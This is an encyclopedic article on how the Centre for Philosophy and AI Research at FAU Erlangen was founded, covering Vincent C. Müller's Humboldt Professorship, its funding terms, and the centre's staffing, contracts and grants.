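# The founding of the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg

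## How Müller was selected and came to Erlangen

The Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) is a research group on the philosophy and ethics of artificial intelligence at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Erlangen, Bavaria. Its director, the philosopher Vincent C. Müller, set it up after winning an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence worth €3.5 million. This German research award pays for a leading researcher's first years of work at a German university after moving from abroad.

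FAU is a public university that dates from the 1740s and covers the whole range of disciplines. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation brings researchers from other countries to Germany and keeps in touch with them afterwards. According to its brochure for award winners, *Information and Recommendations for the Alexander von Humboldt-Professorship* (2025), the foundation dates from 1953 and has a network of more than 31,000 academics. It runs the competition for the Humboldt Professorship, and the federal research ministry pays for the award. The ministry was called the Federal Ministry of Education and Research when Müller was selected and is now the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space.

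### Award, chair and centre

In German research policy, "professorship" can mean a prize or a post, and accounts of Müller's move tend to mix the two meanings. FAU's short interview *What AI is, what it can be and what it should be* (2024) first states that Müller "has held" the Humboldt Professorship at the university for some months, and a few paragraphs later calls it a research prize.

The Humboldt Foundation grants its award to a person. Under its *Regulations on the Use of Funds* (2025), the money belongs to the winner, and the host university manages it as a trustee in the winner's name. The chair is a separate post that belongs to FAU, which undertook to keep Müller on after the award runs out. Müller's own CV also distinguishes the two, describing a "personal science prize" that came "with a permanent professorship". They are confused partly because the foundation's publicity rules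 say that winners should add the Humboldt name to the name of their chair. FAU's page is therefore headed *Chair for Theory and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (Alexander von Humboldt-Professorship)*.

That page refers readers to PAIR, where all the chair's academic work takes place. The centre is a research group within FAU, with its own staff and offices. PAIR's *Centre for Philosophy and AI Research* dates its founding to 2022 and names the award as the source of the funding.

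### Why Germany had an award for AI

The Humboldt Professorship has existed since 2008, with up to ten awards a year in any discipline. The federal government's AI strategy added extra awards for AI. The research ministry explained the reasoning in a February 2019 speech, *zur Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (German government, 2019). It said the contest with the United States and China was first of all a contest for talent, so Germany would create 100 new AI professorships and invest three billion euros by 2025.

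Anja Karliczek, then the research minister, announced the AI awards that May at the ceremony for the year's Humboldt Professors. The Humboldt Foundation published the details in August in *Alexander von Humboldt Professorships for Artificial Intelligence coming* (2019). The foundation would award up to 30 additional professorships by 2024, at six a year, and universities could nominate candidates immediately. Researchers working on the ethical, legal or socio-economic aspects of AI were eligible, as were those in technical disciplines. Hans-Christian Pape, then the foundation's president, justified this by saying that AI research raises questions that "can be answered not only on a technical level".

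A philosopher of AI could in principle also have won one of the ten ordinary Humboldt professorships, which stayed open to every field. The AI line added six places a year from 2020, but not all of them were filled. The OECD counts 18 Humboldt professorships, out of a possible 24, among the 150 AI chairs that the ministry's various measures had supported by 2023.

### How the selection works

Researchers cannot apply for an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship themselves; a German university must nominate them through its rector or president. Selection depends on the nominee's academic standing and on how convincingly the university explains what the nominee would do for its strategic goals, according to the Humboldt Foundation's leaflet *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship* (July 2024). The foundation puts the same two questions to outside experts in *Peer reviews for the Alexander von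 Humboldt Professorship*. The university also has to describe what it will build around the nominee and how it will keep them after the federal money stops, normally with a W3 professorship, the highest grade of professor in Germany.

Anyone already working in Germany is ineligible for a Humboldt Professorship. German citizens can win one only if they have a tenured position abroad or have done academic work there for at least five unbroken years, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Humboldt Professorship*, an online guide for universities. Müller, who is German, easily met this test because he had worked abroad since 1998, first at a college in Greece and then at a Dutch university. Such returns are common, and in 2021 researchers from Germany made up 20 of the 39 nominees and seven of the 17 winners, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Alexander von Humboldt-Professuren 2017 bis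 2021*, a set of tables in its annual report.

The detailed rules now in print date from a few years after Müller's award, but the order of events they describe matches the 2021 press releases. Independent reviewers in Germany and abroad take about six months to assess a nomination. A selection committee of academics from different disciplines, with some ex officio members, then decides by a two-thirds majority. The foundation's headquarters has no vote. The committee meets in April and October, six to seven months after the two yearly deadlines. If FAU kept to that calendar, it submitted Müller's nomination by mid-April 2021.

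From the date of the award letter, winners have four weeks to accept, eight months to conclude appointment negotiations with the university and twelve months to start work in Germany. The foundation may revoke the award if they miss a deadline. A public ceremony in Berlin takes place later.

Much of the negotiation can be finished before the committee reads the nomination. Before the university submits it, the nominee must confirm that he or she will move to Germany permanently if given the award. The foundation also advises universities to discuss salary, teaching duties and staff with the candidate beforehand.

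According to the guide, about one in four nominations succeeds. But the foundation's own tables show that in the years around Müller's selection, from 2017 to 2021, 57 of 134 nominations succeeded, or a little over two in five. The yearly number of awards rose from six in 2019 to 17 in 2021, mostly because of the AI line, which accounted for nine of the 17.

### The autumn 2021 round

Müller was selected in the second round of 2021, in which the committee chose eleven people from 22 nominations. The Humboldt Foundation's *New Alexander von Humboldt Professors selected* lists ten of them as winners. The eleventh, the climate researcher Pierre Gentine, whom the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had nominated, decided to stay at Columbia University in New York to head a new centre for AI-based climate modelling. A nominee's advance promise to move is therefore not very binding.

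Six of the ten winners were in AI. Holger Hoos, a machine learning specialist, was to go to Aachen. The computer scientist Stefanie Jegelka and the mathematician Suvrit Sra, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were to go to the Technical University of Munich. The computer scientist Sven Koenig was to go to Ulm, and the neuroscientist Angela Yu to Darmstadt. Müller was the only philosopher among them.

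Müller was FAU's eighth successful nominee in the competition and its fifth in a row, according to the university's announcement, *Prof. Dr. Vincent C. Müller receives most prestigious international research prize*. Among Bavarian universities, only the Technical University of Munich had clearly more, with Jegelka and Sra as its ninth and tenth.

### Müller's record and the university's plan

Müller studied philosophy, with some cognitive science, linguistics and history, at Marburg, Hamburg, London and Oxford, and took a doctorate at Hamburg in 1999. By then he was already working at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece, where he rose from assistant to full professor and stayed until 2019. PAIR's *Prof. Dr. Vincent Cornelius Müller* lists overlapping research fellowships at Princeton (2005–06), Oxford (2011–15), Leeds (2016–22) and the Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national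 institute for data science and AI (2018–22). In 2019 he became a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, and FAU recruited him from there.

The public case for Müller relied heavily on describing him as a "pioneer". The Humboldt Foundation's dossier on the award, *Vincent C. Müller*, supports this description by noting that he worked on the philosophy and ethics of AI before the subject drew wide public attention, that he was one of the few people from outside computer science to become a fellow of the Turing Institute, and that he advised governments as an expert in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative launched in 2020. The dossier is publicity, and the reviewers' reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which of these points influenced the committee.

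Müller's CV supports the claim better than the dossier does. Between 2009 and 2014 he coordinated two EU-funded projects, EUCogII and EUCogIII, with budgets of €1.8 million and €2 million, most of it held at his small college in Thessaloniki. He also started a series of conferences on the philosophy of AI and edited the volume from the third, held at Leeds in November 2017. He wrote the article on the ethics of AI and robotics in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a standard reference work. Much of this involved organising as well as writing, which matters because a university can win the award only by promising to build something.

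"FAU was looking for someone who was an expert in these issues," Müller told the university's magazine in *The philosophy of artificial intelligence*. "Then they called me." He credited the executive board and the faculties with taking the initiative, and said he liked having colleagues from every discipline in one university. He said so many experts were arriving from abroad because the ethics of AI had been "virtually non-existent in Germany until a few years ago". As a new employee speaking to his employer's magazine, he had reason to be polite, but his account fits a procedure in which the university has to make the first move.

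FAU proposed to build PAIR, and the centre already appears by name in the announcements of Müller's selection, months before he had a contract. It was to be international and interdisciplinary, and a "hub" for AI philosophy at FAU. Müller was to connect technical research with the humanities and reach out to industry and public administration. He was also to help develop a guiding vision of "humane AI" for Germany, meaning AI that serves human purposes.

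The university also planned to cooperate on trustworthy AI systems with the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, an applied research institute in Erlangen. FAU's November announcement describes the collaboration as "being planned". FAU's *New Humboldt Professorship at the Faculty*, a note on the faculty's website, states more firmly that the centre "will also be cooperating" with the institute. None of the announcements gives a budget, date or named project for the collaboration, or names any company or public authority that had agreed to take part.

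The Humboldt Foundation's database has nearly the same paragraphs under the heading "Nominator's project description". This suggests that the centre was part of FAU's case for the award from the start, though the text cannot be the nomination itself, because it says Müller has already been selected.

### From selection to ceremony

The news came out on 25 November 2021, the date of the Bavarian government's *Drei weitere Alexander von Humboldt-Professuren für bayerische Universitäten* (2021), in which the state's science minister congratulated both universities. Müller had by then won the committee's vote but did not yet have a job in Erlangen. According to FAU's announcement, he was already negotiating the terms of his appointment. According to the faculty's undated note, the talks would begin "shortly" and the formal call to the chair was still to come.

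When the foundation's annual report for 2021 went to press, only eight of that year's 17 winners had concluded their negotiations. Müller's succeeded, and he started on 1 June 2022, a little over six months after the announcement and within the twelve months that the rules allow.

The Humboldt Foundation held the ceremony almost a year later, on 11 May 2023. Its *Invitation* (2023) gives the venue as Deutsche Telekom's office in Berlin. FAU's *Alexander von Humboldt professorship in the name of human-centered AI* reports on the event with a photograph of Müller and FAU's president, Joachim Hornegger. The foundation's *New Humboldt Professorships conferred* records that Sabine Döring, a state secretary in the research ministry, and Robert Schlögl, the foundation's new president, handed awards to twelve professors. Seven of the twelve held AI awards.

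Sources date Müller's award to either 2021 or 2022. The foundation's database gives both on one page, with 2021 as the programme year and 2022 under honours. The statistics in its annual report go by the year of selection, which puts Müller in 2021. The foundation's dossier, Müller's CV and the entry in FAU's research database, *Alexander von Humboldt-Professur*, all give 2022.

The dates differ because the foundation has no single point at which it considers the award given. According to a footnote in the annual report, winners receive the prize and then negotiate with the university, which would date the award from the committee's choice and the award letter. According to the press release on the autumn round, winners negotiate first and receive the prize in 2022 if the talks succeed, which would date it from the completed appointment. Both dates are correct, since Müller was selected in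 November 2021 and appointed in the first half of 2022.

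## What the professorship pays and on what terms

### The award and FAU's contribution

The Humboldt Foundation long advertised its professorship with a larger sum than Müller received. Its magazine, *Humboldt Kosmos* (2018), marked ten years of the programme with an editorial that began "five million euros". That was the maximum until the end of 2025. Over five years, researchers in experimental fields received €5 million and those in theoretical fields, including philosophy, received €3.5 million, probably because experimental researchers have laboratories to equip.

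The legally binding German version of the rules qualifies the two sums with "in der Regel" (as a rule), so the Humboldt Foundation can make exceptions. The English version omits this phrase, which makes the sums look fixed. Müller's €3.5 million is the standard amount for a theoretical field.

FAU added matching funds to the award. PAIR's *Funded Projects*, the centre's list of grants, puts the award at €3.5 million and the matching funds at about €1.5 million. FAU's profile page, *Prof. Vincent C. Müller*, gives the same figure and names FAU as the source. The profile shares some wording with Müller's CV, so the two pages probably don't confirm the figure independently. Neither gives a breakdown, so the €1.5 million could be cash, staff posts, rooms or a mixture, and the period it covers is unclear.

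"Matching" is also a loose word here, since FAU contributes about 43 cents for each euro of the award. The Humboldt Foundation sets no ratio, but it expects the university to make a "substantial contribution" from the start, beyond basic equipment and facilities. Under its current guidance, the size and type of the contribution count as a sign of how much the nomination matters to the university.

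### Which version of the rules applies

Anyone who accepts the award also accepts the Humboldt Foundation's regulations on how to use it. The April 2025 edition covers all Humboldt Professorships financed under the federal AI strategy, including Müller's. The edition in force when he started in 2022 does not seem to be online, and some details may have differed. But the main terms (the two sums, the five years and the flat rate for the university) were the same on the foundation's website in April 2024.

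The 2025 edition probably binds Müller in any case. The foundation may change the regulations at any time if the changes are reasonable for the winner and it announces them in writing. A winner who does not object within four weeks counts as having agreed. If the winner objects, the foundation may stop the funding.

### What the money can pay for

Under the Humboldt Foundation's regulations, winners choose their own research but must carry it out at the university that nominated them. They can spend the award on anything the research requires, including staff, equipment, materials and travel. They can also set money aside for fellowships, particularly for guest researchers from abroad. According to the foundation's FAQ, mobile phones, staff outings and meals for invited guests are also allowable expenses. Because a philosopher needs little equipment, Müller presumably spends most of his research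 money on people.

As trustee of the award, FAU legally employs the staff, and its ordinary rules on public money apply to hiring, travel and contracts. The foundation promises winners that they will be "virtually unaffected by administrative constraints", which seems optimistic because every contract goes through the personnel office of a German state university. FAU must, however, guarantee in writing that the winner can work with a high degree of independence, has all the rights of a professor and takes part in the department's budget decisions.

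The winner must be present at the university regularly and permanently, and must tell the foundation about any change to the research plan that is more than minor. The winner may accept other grants but must report any application for funding for the same purpose. Two funders may not pay for the same project, and the university must keep the budgets of closely related projects strictly separate.

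The award can also fund the professor's own pay. The university decides how much of it the professor may take as personal income, up to €180,000 a year. In justified cases the foundation can raise this limit to €250,000 at the university's request. The limit applies only to income from the award, so the university or anyone else may pay the professor more. Müller's salary is not public and can't be inferred from the limit, because he may earn less than €180,000, or FAU may pay part or all of his salary from its own budget.

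### The university's 15%

The €3.5 million award includes a 15% administrative flat rate for FAU's overheads. The German regulations describe it as a share "aus dem Preisgeld" (from the award money), and the Humboldt Foundation's form for requesting funds lists it among the items that add up to the total. The foundation calculates it on the original award, without interest.

The university can use this share for offices, maintenance, accounting and personnel administration. It can also use it to make the move attractive, for instance by helping the winner's partner find work or by making up for pension rights lost abroad. The Humboldt Foundation says the general purpose is to help the university make an offer "too good to refuse". If the university doesn't need all of its share, it may give the rest back to the winner for research.

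### A worked budget

On these terms, a €3.5 million award divides as follows over five years. The three rows differ only in how much the professor takes as income.

| Income drawn from the award | Flat rate (15%) | Professor's income | Left for staff and research | Left per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €525,000 | €0 | €2,975,000 | €595,000 |
| €180,000 a year (standard ceiling) | €525,000 | €900,000 | €2,075,000 | €415,000 |
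| €250,000 a year (by exception) | €525,000 | €1,250,000 | €1,725,000 | €345,000 |

The middle row is a reasonable guide to the scale of the award, but it is not Müller's actual budget. It leaves €415,000 a year for staff, travel, conferences and guests. An experimental researcher with €5 million and the same income would have €670,000 a year. If the foundation had paid the flat rate on top of the award, the €415,000 would be €520,000.

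If all €1.5 million of FAU's matching funds were cash for research and FAU spent it within the same five years, it would add €300,000 a year and bring the middle row to €715,000. This is an upper estimate, because some of the money may take the form of posts or facilities that the university would have provided anyway.

### Instalments, reports and audits

The foundation pays in instalments, at the winner's request. Before the first payment, the winner has to conclude the appointment negotiations and submit a signed agreement with the university, a project outline and a financial plan, all by the eight-month deadline. Payments also depend on whether money is available in the federal budget.

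At the end of each year, a university may hold no more than 20% of what the Humboldt Foundation paid it that year, apart from justified exceptions. If the foundation paid €700,000, a fifth of Müller's award, the limit would be €140,000. The university must spend any interest on the research.

By 30 April each year, the winner sends the foundation a short report on the previous year's work and a statement of spending. The winner certifies that the money was spent as intended, the university's administration certifies the figures, and its internal auditors check both. A university without internal auditors has to hire an outside auditor. The foundation may show the reports on the work to its peer reviewers. The research ministry and the Federal Audit Office, which checks the federal government's spending, can inspect the books at any time.

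A detailed final report is due within four months of the end of the funding, and the university must return any unspent money. Nobody is required to publish the reports, and Müller's do not seem to be public.

### If the professor leaves early

Whether the award goes to a person or a university matters most if the person leaves. For example, a professor on Müller's terms might take a job elsewhere after three years, when the foundation would have paid out €2.1 million of the €3.5 million.

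Under the Humboldt Foundation's regulations, the equipment belongs to the university from the moment of purchase, and anything that cost more than €800 goes into the university's inventory for further scientific use. The professor can take equipment only to another institution in Germany, and only if both the university and the foundation agree. This matters little for a philosophy centre, which probably owns not much more than computers and furniture.

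If a winner breaks off the sponsorship, the foundation may stop paying and can revoke the award in part or in full. Payments for the time after the sponsorship ends must be returned, and the foundation can charge interest at five percentage points above the base rate. If the winner is not to blame, the foundation can be more lenient and let the winner keep what it has paid up to then. No clause allows the university to use the €1.4 million that the foundation has not yet paid out to fund a successor or the research group.

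The regulations are much less clear on several practical matters. They don't specify whether a winner could take the rest of the award to another German university. The clause on equipment refers to such a move, but winners must spend the money at the institution that took them in, so a transfer would at least need the foundation's consent. The regulations also don't specify who pays staff whose contracts run beyond the professor's departure, though it would probably be FAU, as their employer. It is also unclear whether the university would have to return part of its 15%, and whether the foundation would reclaim money from the professor, as recipient, or from the university that holds it.

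FAU's matching funds are outside these regulations. What happened to them would depend on FAU's own agreement with Müller, which is not public.

### When the money runs out

Müller started on 1 June 2022, so five years counted from that day would end on 31 May 2027. PAIR and the FAU profile both list the award as running from 2022 to 2027. The regulations are vague about when the five years begin. They make the money available "immediately after the conferment of the award", but the university cannot receive any until the appointment negotiations are over. The award probably ends in mid-2027, though the foundation has not published an exact date.

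The foundation can extend the period by up to two years, in Müller's case to the end of May 2029. Neither the foundation nor FAU seems to have announced an extension, and as of July 2026 PAIR's list still showed 2027 as the final year.

PAIR's *Director of Research* (2023), a June 2023 advertisement for a research director, gives a later date for the end of the funding. It states that a permanent contract would depend on funding "beyond AvH Funding (ca. 09/28)", where AvH is the usual abbreviation for Alexander von Humboldt. September 2028 is 16 months after the end of the professorship's five years, so Müller may have been counting on an extension. But the advertised job was to begin on 1 September 2023, and five years from that day also end in September 2028. The date could come from a different way of counting or be a rough guess, so it is weak evidence that the foundation had agreed to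 an extension.

An extension would give Müller more time, but apparently no more money, since the regulations mention no additional sum. In the middle row of the budget, the €2,075,000 for staff and research would come to about €296,000 a year over seven years instead of €415,000 a year over five. Winners can draw personal income from the award for only five years, so FAU would have to pay Müller's whole salary during the extension. He would also need to have money left, and saving it carries some risk because every payment depends on that year's federal budget.

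### The more generous terms since December 2025

The Humboldt Foundation announced better terms in December 2025 in *More attractive funding for cutting-edge research* (2025). The maximum award doubled to €10 million, and the standard period lengthened from five years to seven. The university's flat rate rose to 20%, and the rules on salaries became more flexible. The money comes from the Global Minds Initiative Germany, a federal programme to attract researchers from abroad.

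Universities now calculate how much they need, between €3.5 million and €10 million, and the Humboldt Foundation's guidance no longer sets separate amounts for theoretical and experimental fields. A university that nominated a philosopher today could therefore ask for much more than Müller received. But the minimum award of €3.5 million now leaves less per year for the professor's income and research combined. After the 20% flat rate, it provides €400,000 a year over seven years, compared with €595,000 a year for the same sum under the old terms.

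The reform probably does not cover Müller. According to the foundation's programme page, the better-funded professorships start in 2026, and neither that page nor the press release mentions existing holders. Under the earlier terms, the press release explains, holders could apply for a two-year extension. If those terms still apply to existing holders, Müller would have to apply for the two years that new winners get automatically.

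### The post after the award

The Humboldt Foundation pays for the first years on the understanding that the university will pay for the later ones, usually through a W3 professorship. The university has to plan for this post in its nomination and secure it from the beginning. The foundation also advises the university to make sure that the professor's income does not fall when the award ends.

In 2024 the Humboldt Foundation normally expected a professor to do at least ten years of productive work from the start of the funding, which in Müller's case would mean until 2032. A university whose candidate would retire sooner had to explain what it would do, such as offer a senior professorship. The foundation now expects twelve years.

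These expectations are part of the nomination. The standard agreement that the winner and the university sign before the first payment covers the winner's independence, rights as a professor and the audits, but has no clause on a permanent post. Müller's appointment at FAU, which he describes as permanent, therefore protects him after 2027 more than the award's regulations do.

The promise also covers only the professor. The Humboldt Foundation hopes for "sustainable structural change" at the university but does not oblige it to keep the professor's staff or a centre. The foundation describes the flat rate as a tool to ease the move to the university's own financing, but its 2024 guidance states that universities cannot build reserves from it "any more", which implies that they once could. It is unclear whether FAU could still do so in 2022. If it could not, it has to find the money for the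 years after the award elsewhere in its budget.

### The 2017 evaluation

The consultancy Technopolis Group evaluated the programme, including whether universities keep their Humboldt Professors in practice. The evaluation covered 50 award winners from 2008 to 2015. The evaluators conducted case studies and interviews, analysed publications, and sent an online survey to all the winners and to representatives of the host institutions.

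The Humboldt Foundation's *Evaluation of the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship* (2017) was favourable overall, concluding that the programme had strengthened top-level research and made German institutions more international. The evaluators attributed this to the flexible use of funds, clear focus, efficient processing, and well-proportioned budget and duration. Neither the foundation's summary nor Technopolis's gives the number of winners who stayed in Germany after their funding ended.

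The evaluation came too early to show much about whether universities kept their promise. Anyone who started in 2011 or later was still within the first five years at the end of 2015. Only the earliest winners had moved onto their university's ordinary budget, and they had not been on it for long.

The results may not apply to Müller for other reasons too. The survey respondents had received the money or worked for institutions that had benefited from it, and the summaries include no comparison with professors recruited in other ways. The summaries also do not separate theoretical fields from experimental ones, where a laboratory might give the professor and the university a stronger reason to stay together. The AI awards began only in 2020, and the Humboldt Foundation's list of completed evaluations has no later study of the professorship.

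According to the summaries, Humboldt Professors often become central to building centres that span a university's faculties, which is the finding closest to FAU's plan. The summaries give no figures for how often this happens or how many of these centres outlasted the award. Still, a centre like PAIR was a familiar use of the professorship by the time FAU proposed one.

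## How the centre was set up within the university

### What "founded in 2022" means

PAIR gives 2022 as its founding year on its home page and has repeated the date in job advertisements since June 2023. Neither PAIR nor FAU seems to have published a founding document or an exact founding date. FAU had already used the name in its announcements of November 2021. Müller took up his post as director in June 2022, and the funding also came that year. The first researchers and the offices came later.

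PAIR's *Current Job Ads*, a dated list of the centre's vacancies, puts the first advertisement in October 2022. PhilJobs, a job board for philosophers, posted it on 4 November as *2 Research Fellowships in Philosophy or Ethics of AI*, with a statement that FAU "is setting up" the centre. The first two fellows, Aliya Dewey from Arizona and Leonard Dung from Bochum, joined in February 2023, according to PAIR's *Media*, a chronology of its news and press coverage. The centre's staff for its first eight months therefore probably consisted of Müller and at most a secretary.

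The offices took longer still to complete. On 21 June 2023, PAIR (2023) announced that its corridor on the third floor of Werner-von-Siemens-Straße 61 was "getting closer to completion" and that it had "realistic proposals" from the planners. A week earlier, it had promised applicants a "lively and modern workplace". The centre stayed at this address until spring 2025. In May 2025, PAIR (2025) reported its move to a renovated building at Nürnberger Straße 74, along with three FAU departments: data science, digital humanities and social studies, and AI in biomedical engineering.

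FAU's publicity makes the centre look younger than it was. In its report on the award ceremony in May 2023, FAU wrote that plans for the institute were "in the pipeline", although two fellows had been working there since February. FAU had copied that sentence word for word from its December 2022 magazine, so it is poor evidence of the centre's status in May. The January 2024 interview in which FAU quoted Müller on what the centre "will be named" is probably out of date too. In its introduction, FAU wrote that he had been in post for "a few months", when he had been there for a year and a half.

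The director's arrival and the award can reasonably be dated to 2022. PAIR became a working group with more than one researcher in February 2023.

### The chair, the institute and the missing department

Müller's chair belongs to FAU's Institute for Science in Society. According to FAU's *Institute “Science in Society” (SiS)*, the institute consists of two chairs, Müller's and Maria Rentetzi's chair of Science, Technology and Gender Studies. It is part of the Department of Social Sciences and Philosophy, within the Faculty of Humanities, Social Sciences, and Theology.

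The advertisement of November 2022 had instead placed the centre in "a new department of Science and Technology Studies (STS)". STS studies how science and technology develop within society. In July 2023, JMU Libraries at James Madison University in Virginia repeated the phrase in *Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR)* (2023). But FAU's list of departments does not include one for STS, and the planned department most likely became the two-chair institute. Either FAU scaled the plan down, or "department" was only a loose translation of the German *Institut*. Neither the university nor the centre has explained the change.

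The two chairs seem to have little to do with each other day to day. Rentetzi's work includes the history of nuclear science and science diplomacy. The page for FAU's *Lehrstuhl für Science, Technology, and Gender Studies* is on the Institute of Sociology's website and gives an address in a different building from PAIR's.

### No formal status of its own

Many German universities have centres with their own statutes, boards and budgets, and FAU has a set procedure for creating them. Its Senate adopted statutes for central research institutions in September 2020. FAU's *New structure for central research institutions* describes three types. Profile Centers and Research Centers run for seven years, a term the university can extend. Competence Centers are permanent but are evaluated every seven years.

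PAIR is none of these. The full list in FAU's *Central research institutions* does not include it, but does include a human rights centre and ZIWIS, a permanent Competence Center for applied philosophy of science, whose subject is close to PAIR's. PAIR is also missing from FAU's 2026 list of Research Centers.

The university's research database has no entry for PAIR as a unit either. FAU's *Institut für Science in Society* lists the two chairs as the institute's only subordinate units. The database records outside grants under Müller's chair even when someone else at PAIR leads the project.

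Neither FAU nor PAIR appears to have published any statutes or a separate budget for the centre. Administratively, PAIR is the name under which the chair and its project staff work. This arrangement spares PAIR a seven-year term and a formal evaluation, but no written rule obliges FAU to run a centre, or to give it a director, once the chair has a different holder.

### How the centre is organised

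Müller directs the centre. Sascha Benjamin Fink, previously a junior professor of neurophilosophy in Magdeburg, is director of research under him. In early 2026, PAIR's *Directorate* also listed an assistant director of research, the doctoral researcher Miriam Gorr, who coordinates the visiting fellowships and organises the weekly research seminar. The centre's working language is English, though knowing some German helps applicants for posts on German federal projects.

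In June 2023, the PhilJobs listing *PhD Student (Philosophy or Ethics of AI)* described PAIR's planned membership. The core members would be directors, research fellows, doctoral students, visiting fellows and affiliated FAU academics. PAIR would also have outside associates, sponsors, interns, "friends" and an Advisory Committee. Most of the core groups exist. The centre's staff pages have headings for affiliates and alumni but do not mention an Advisory Committee, so PAIR may never have appointed one.

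PAIR offers up to eight visiting fellowships a year, each lasting one to three months. Junior fellows receive €1,500 to €2,500 a month and senior fellows €2,500 to €3,000, plus €500 for travel. The lower rates are for people who have a salary elsewhere. Eight senior fellows on the top rate for three months would cost only €76,000 a year. In exchange, visitors give a talk, attend the seminar and spend most Mondays to Wednesdays at the centre. PAIR's *People* lists seven visitors for 2025, from places including Berkeley, Barcelona and the Chinese Academy.

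### Staff numbers

According to the November 2022 advertisement, the first team would consist of three research fellows, four doctoral students, a manager, a secretary, a visiting fellow and the professor. The table compares this plan with later counts and leaves out visitors, the director and, where PAIR counted the post separately, the director of research.

| Date | Postdoctoral researchers | Doctoral researchers | Support staff |
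|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 (plan) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| About early 2024 (undated) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| May 2024 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 or 2025 (undated) | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 2025 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| February 2026 | about 12 researchers in all | (included) | not specified |

The May 2024 figures come from PhilJobs' *PAIR Research Fellowship in Philosophy/Ethics of AI & Political Philosophy*, in which PAIR counted 13 core members. Outside projects funded two of the six postdocs in that row. The most recent figure, "a dozen researchers", is from PhilJobs' *PhD in Ethics of AI*.

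PAIR reached its planned size within about two years and then exceeded it, mostly with postdocs. The rise from four doctoral researchers to six may be overstated, because the six names on the 2025 staff page include Anthony Seaboyer, who teaches at the Royal Military College of Canada and so is presumably not on the Erlangen payroll. The page lists only four people as research fellows, so the figure of six postdocs probably includes Fink or the staff of individual projects.

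PAIR built up its administration much more slowly. At first it had a director of research, a post that was not in the 2022 plan, instead of the planned manager. The centre advertised two half-time assistant posts in early 2025 and a half-time "Admin Lead" post in 2026, with a deadline of 5 June.

The early fellows did not stay long. Dung returned to Bochum in September 2024, about 19 months into a job advertised as lasting three years. By 2025 Dewey had gone to Pittsburgh and two other members to Delft and Amsterdam. This turnover is normal for a young centre, and its postdocs finding jobs elsewhere may even be a good sign.

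### Contracts

All academic posts PAIR has advertised are fixed-term. Research fellows get three years at full pay, on the standard grade for academic staff at German state universities, which paid about €55,000 to €73,000 a year before tax in 2024. Doctoral students also get three years, but at 65% of a full salary, which came to about €33,000 in 2023 and €38,000 in 2026.

PAIR's promises about future employment became more cautious. In 2022 it offered its growing team "a perspective for permanent contracts". In June 2023, in the PhilJobs advertisement *Research Fellow, Philosophy or Ethics of AI* (2023), it told applicants that good performance would bring an extension, but that employment after the award would depend on the funding at that time. By May 2024 it had dropped the line about good performance, and any employment beyond 36 months depended on funding.

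The director of research had the shortest initial contract, at two years, though PAIR said permanent employment was "intended" if later funding allowed it. Fink was still in the post in early 2026, so the contract must have been extended or replaced. Whether it is now permanent is not public.

Several contracts run longer than the funding PAIR named for them. The K3I-Cycling fellowship was to last from October 2024 to September 2027, although PAIR lists the project as ending in 2025. The doctoral posts PAIR advertised in February 2026 could start as late as October and would then run to autumn 2029, more than two years after the award is due to end. In mid-2026 the centre was planning further doctoral posts from June 2027. FAU presumably expects to fund the later years from other sources, but neither it nor PAIR has named them.

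### Grants from outside the university

The centre used third-party funding from its first appointments onward. The professorship paid for one of the two fellowships of November 2022, and a federal research project paid for the other. That project was probably K3I-Cycling, which studies the use of AI in recycling and is the only federal grant that PAIR lists as starting in 2022.

PAIR publishes a list of its grants, but many of the amounts are for large consortia, so the next table separates each project's total from the part that comes to Erlangen. DFG stands for the German Research Foundation, Germany's main public funder of academic research.

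| Project | Funder | Whole project | Share for PAIR or FAU | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3I-Cycling (AI in recycling) | Federal research ministry | €13.5 million | €273,000 | 2025 |
| PsychedELSI (psychedelics in psychiatry) | Federal research ministry | €797,000 | €154,000 | 2026 |
| PhiMiSci (a journal) | DFG | €710,000 | €355,000 | 2026 |
| Investigating Conversational AI | Australian Research Council | A$430,000 | A$15,000 | 2026 |
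| SENSOR (sensory engineering) | DFG and a British council | €364,000 + £418,000 | €364,000 | 2027 |
| PSYTRANS (psychedelics across cultures) | EU research network | €300,000 + NT$8.6 million | €62,400 | 2027 |
| COMPAIN (pain) | EU research network | €340,000 + NT$6.9 million | €164,400 | 2027 |
| creAIte (AI in the cultural sector) | Research Council of Norway | NOK 12 million (about €1 million) | €22,000 | 2028 |
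| AI in Biomedicine (master's programme) | Bavarian ministry | not given | about €250,000 | 2032 |
| TransFORming Human Rights | DFG | about €32 million | not given | 2032 |

The Erlangen shares add up to about €1.64 million over ten years, a little under half of Müller's award. The consortium totals are much larger, with PAIR's part making up 2% of K3I-Cycling and 2% of creAIte.

The human rights project is a Cluster of Excellence, one of the large, long-running research groups for which German universities compete nationally. It could turn out to be the most valuable of these grants for PAIR, since Müller is one of the principal investigators, but PAIR does not state its own share. The €250,000 for the master's programme is spread over seven years, which comes to about €36,000 a year, slightly less than one doctoral student's gross salary.

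About two thirds of the known money (€1.1 million) comes from Fink's five projects, which cover pain, psychedelics, perception and a journal for the philosophy of mind. Only a small part of this work is on AI, but the grants help the centre's AI research indirectly because PAIR combines them with other money. For example, COMPAIN pays for half of one fellowship, and the fellow may spend the rest of their time on the philosophy of AI, according to PhilJobs' *PAIR/COMPAIN Research Fellowship in Philosophy of AI*.

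The university's research database gives exact dates for three of these grants. PhiMiSci, at FAU's *Lehrstuhl für Theory and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, runs from 1 March 2024 to 30 April 2026, although PAIR gives its start as 2023. SENSOR ends on 28 February 2027 and PSYTRANS on 30 April 2027, just before the award does.

### What the centre does

PAIR sums up its programme in three questions: what AI is, what it can be and what it should be. The first two are theoretical and the third is ethical. Its fellows work on fairly different topics. For example, Ian Robertson studies whether people can learn from AI as they learn from human experts, and Björn Lundgren works on privacy and the methods of AI ethics.

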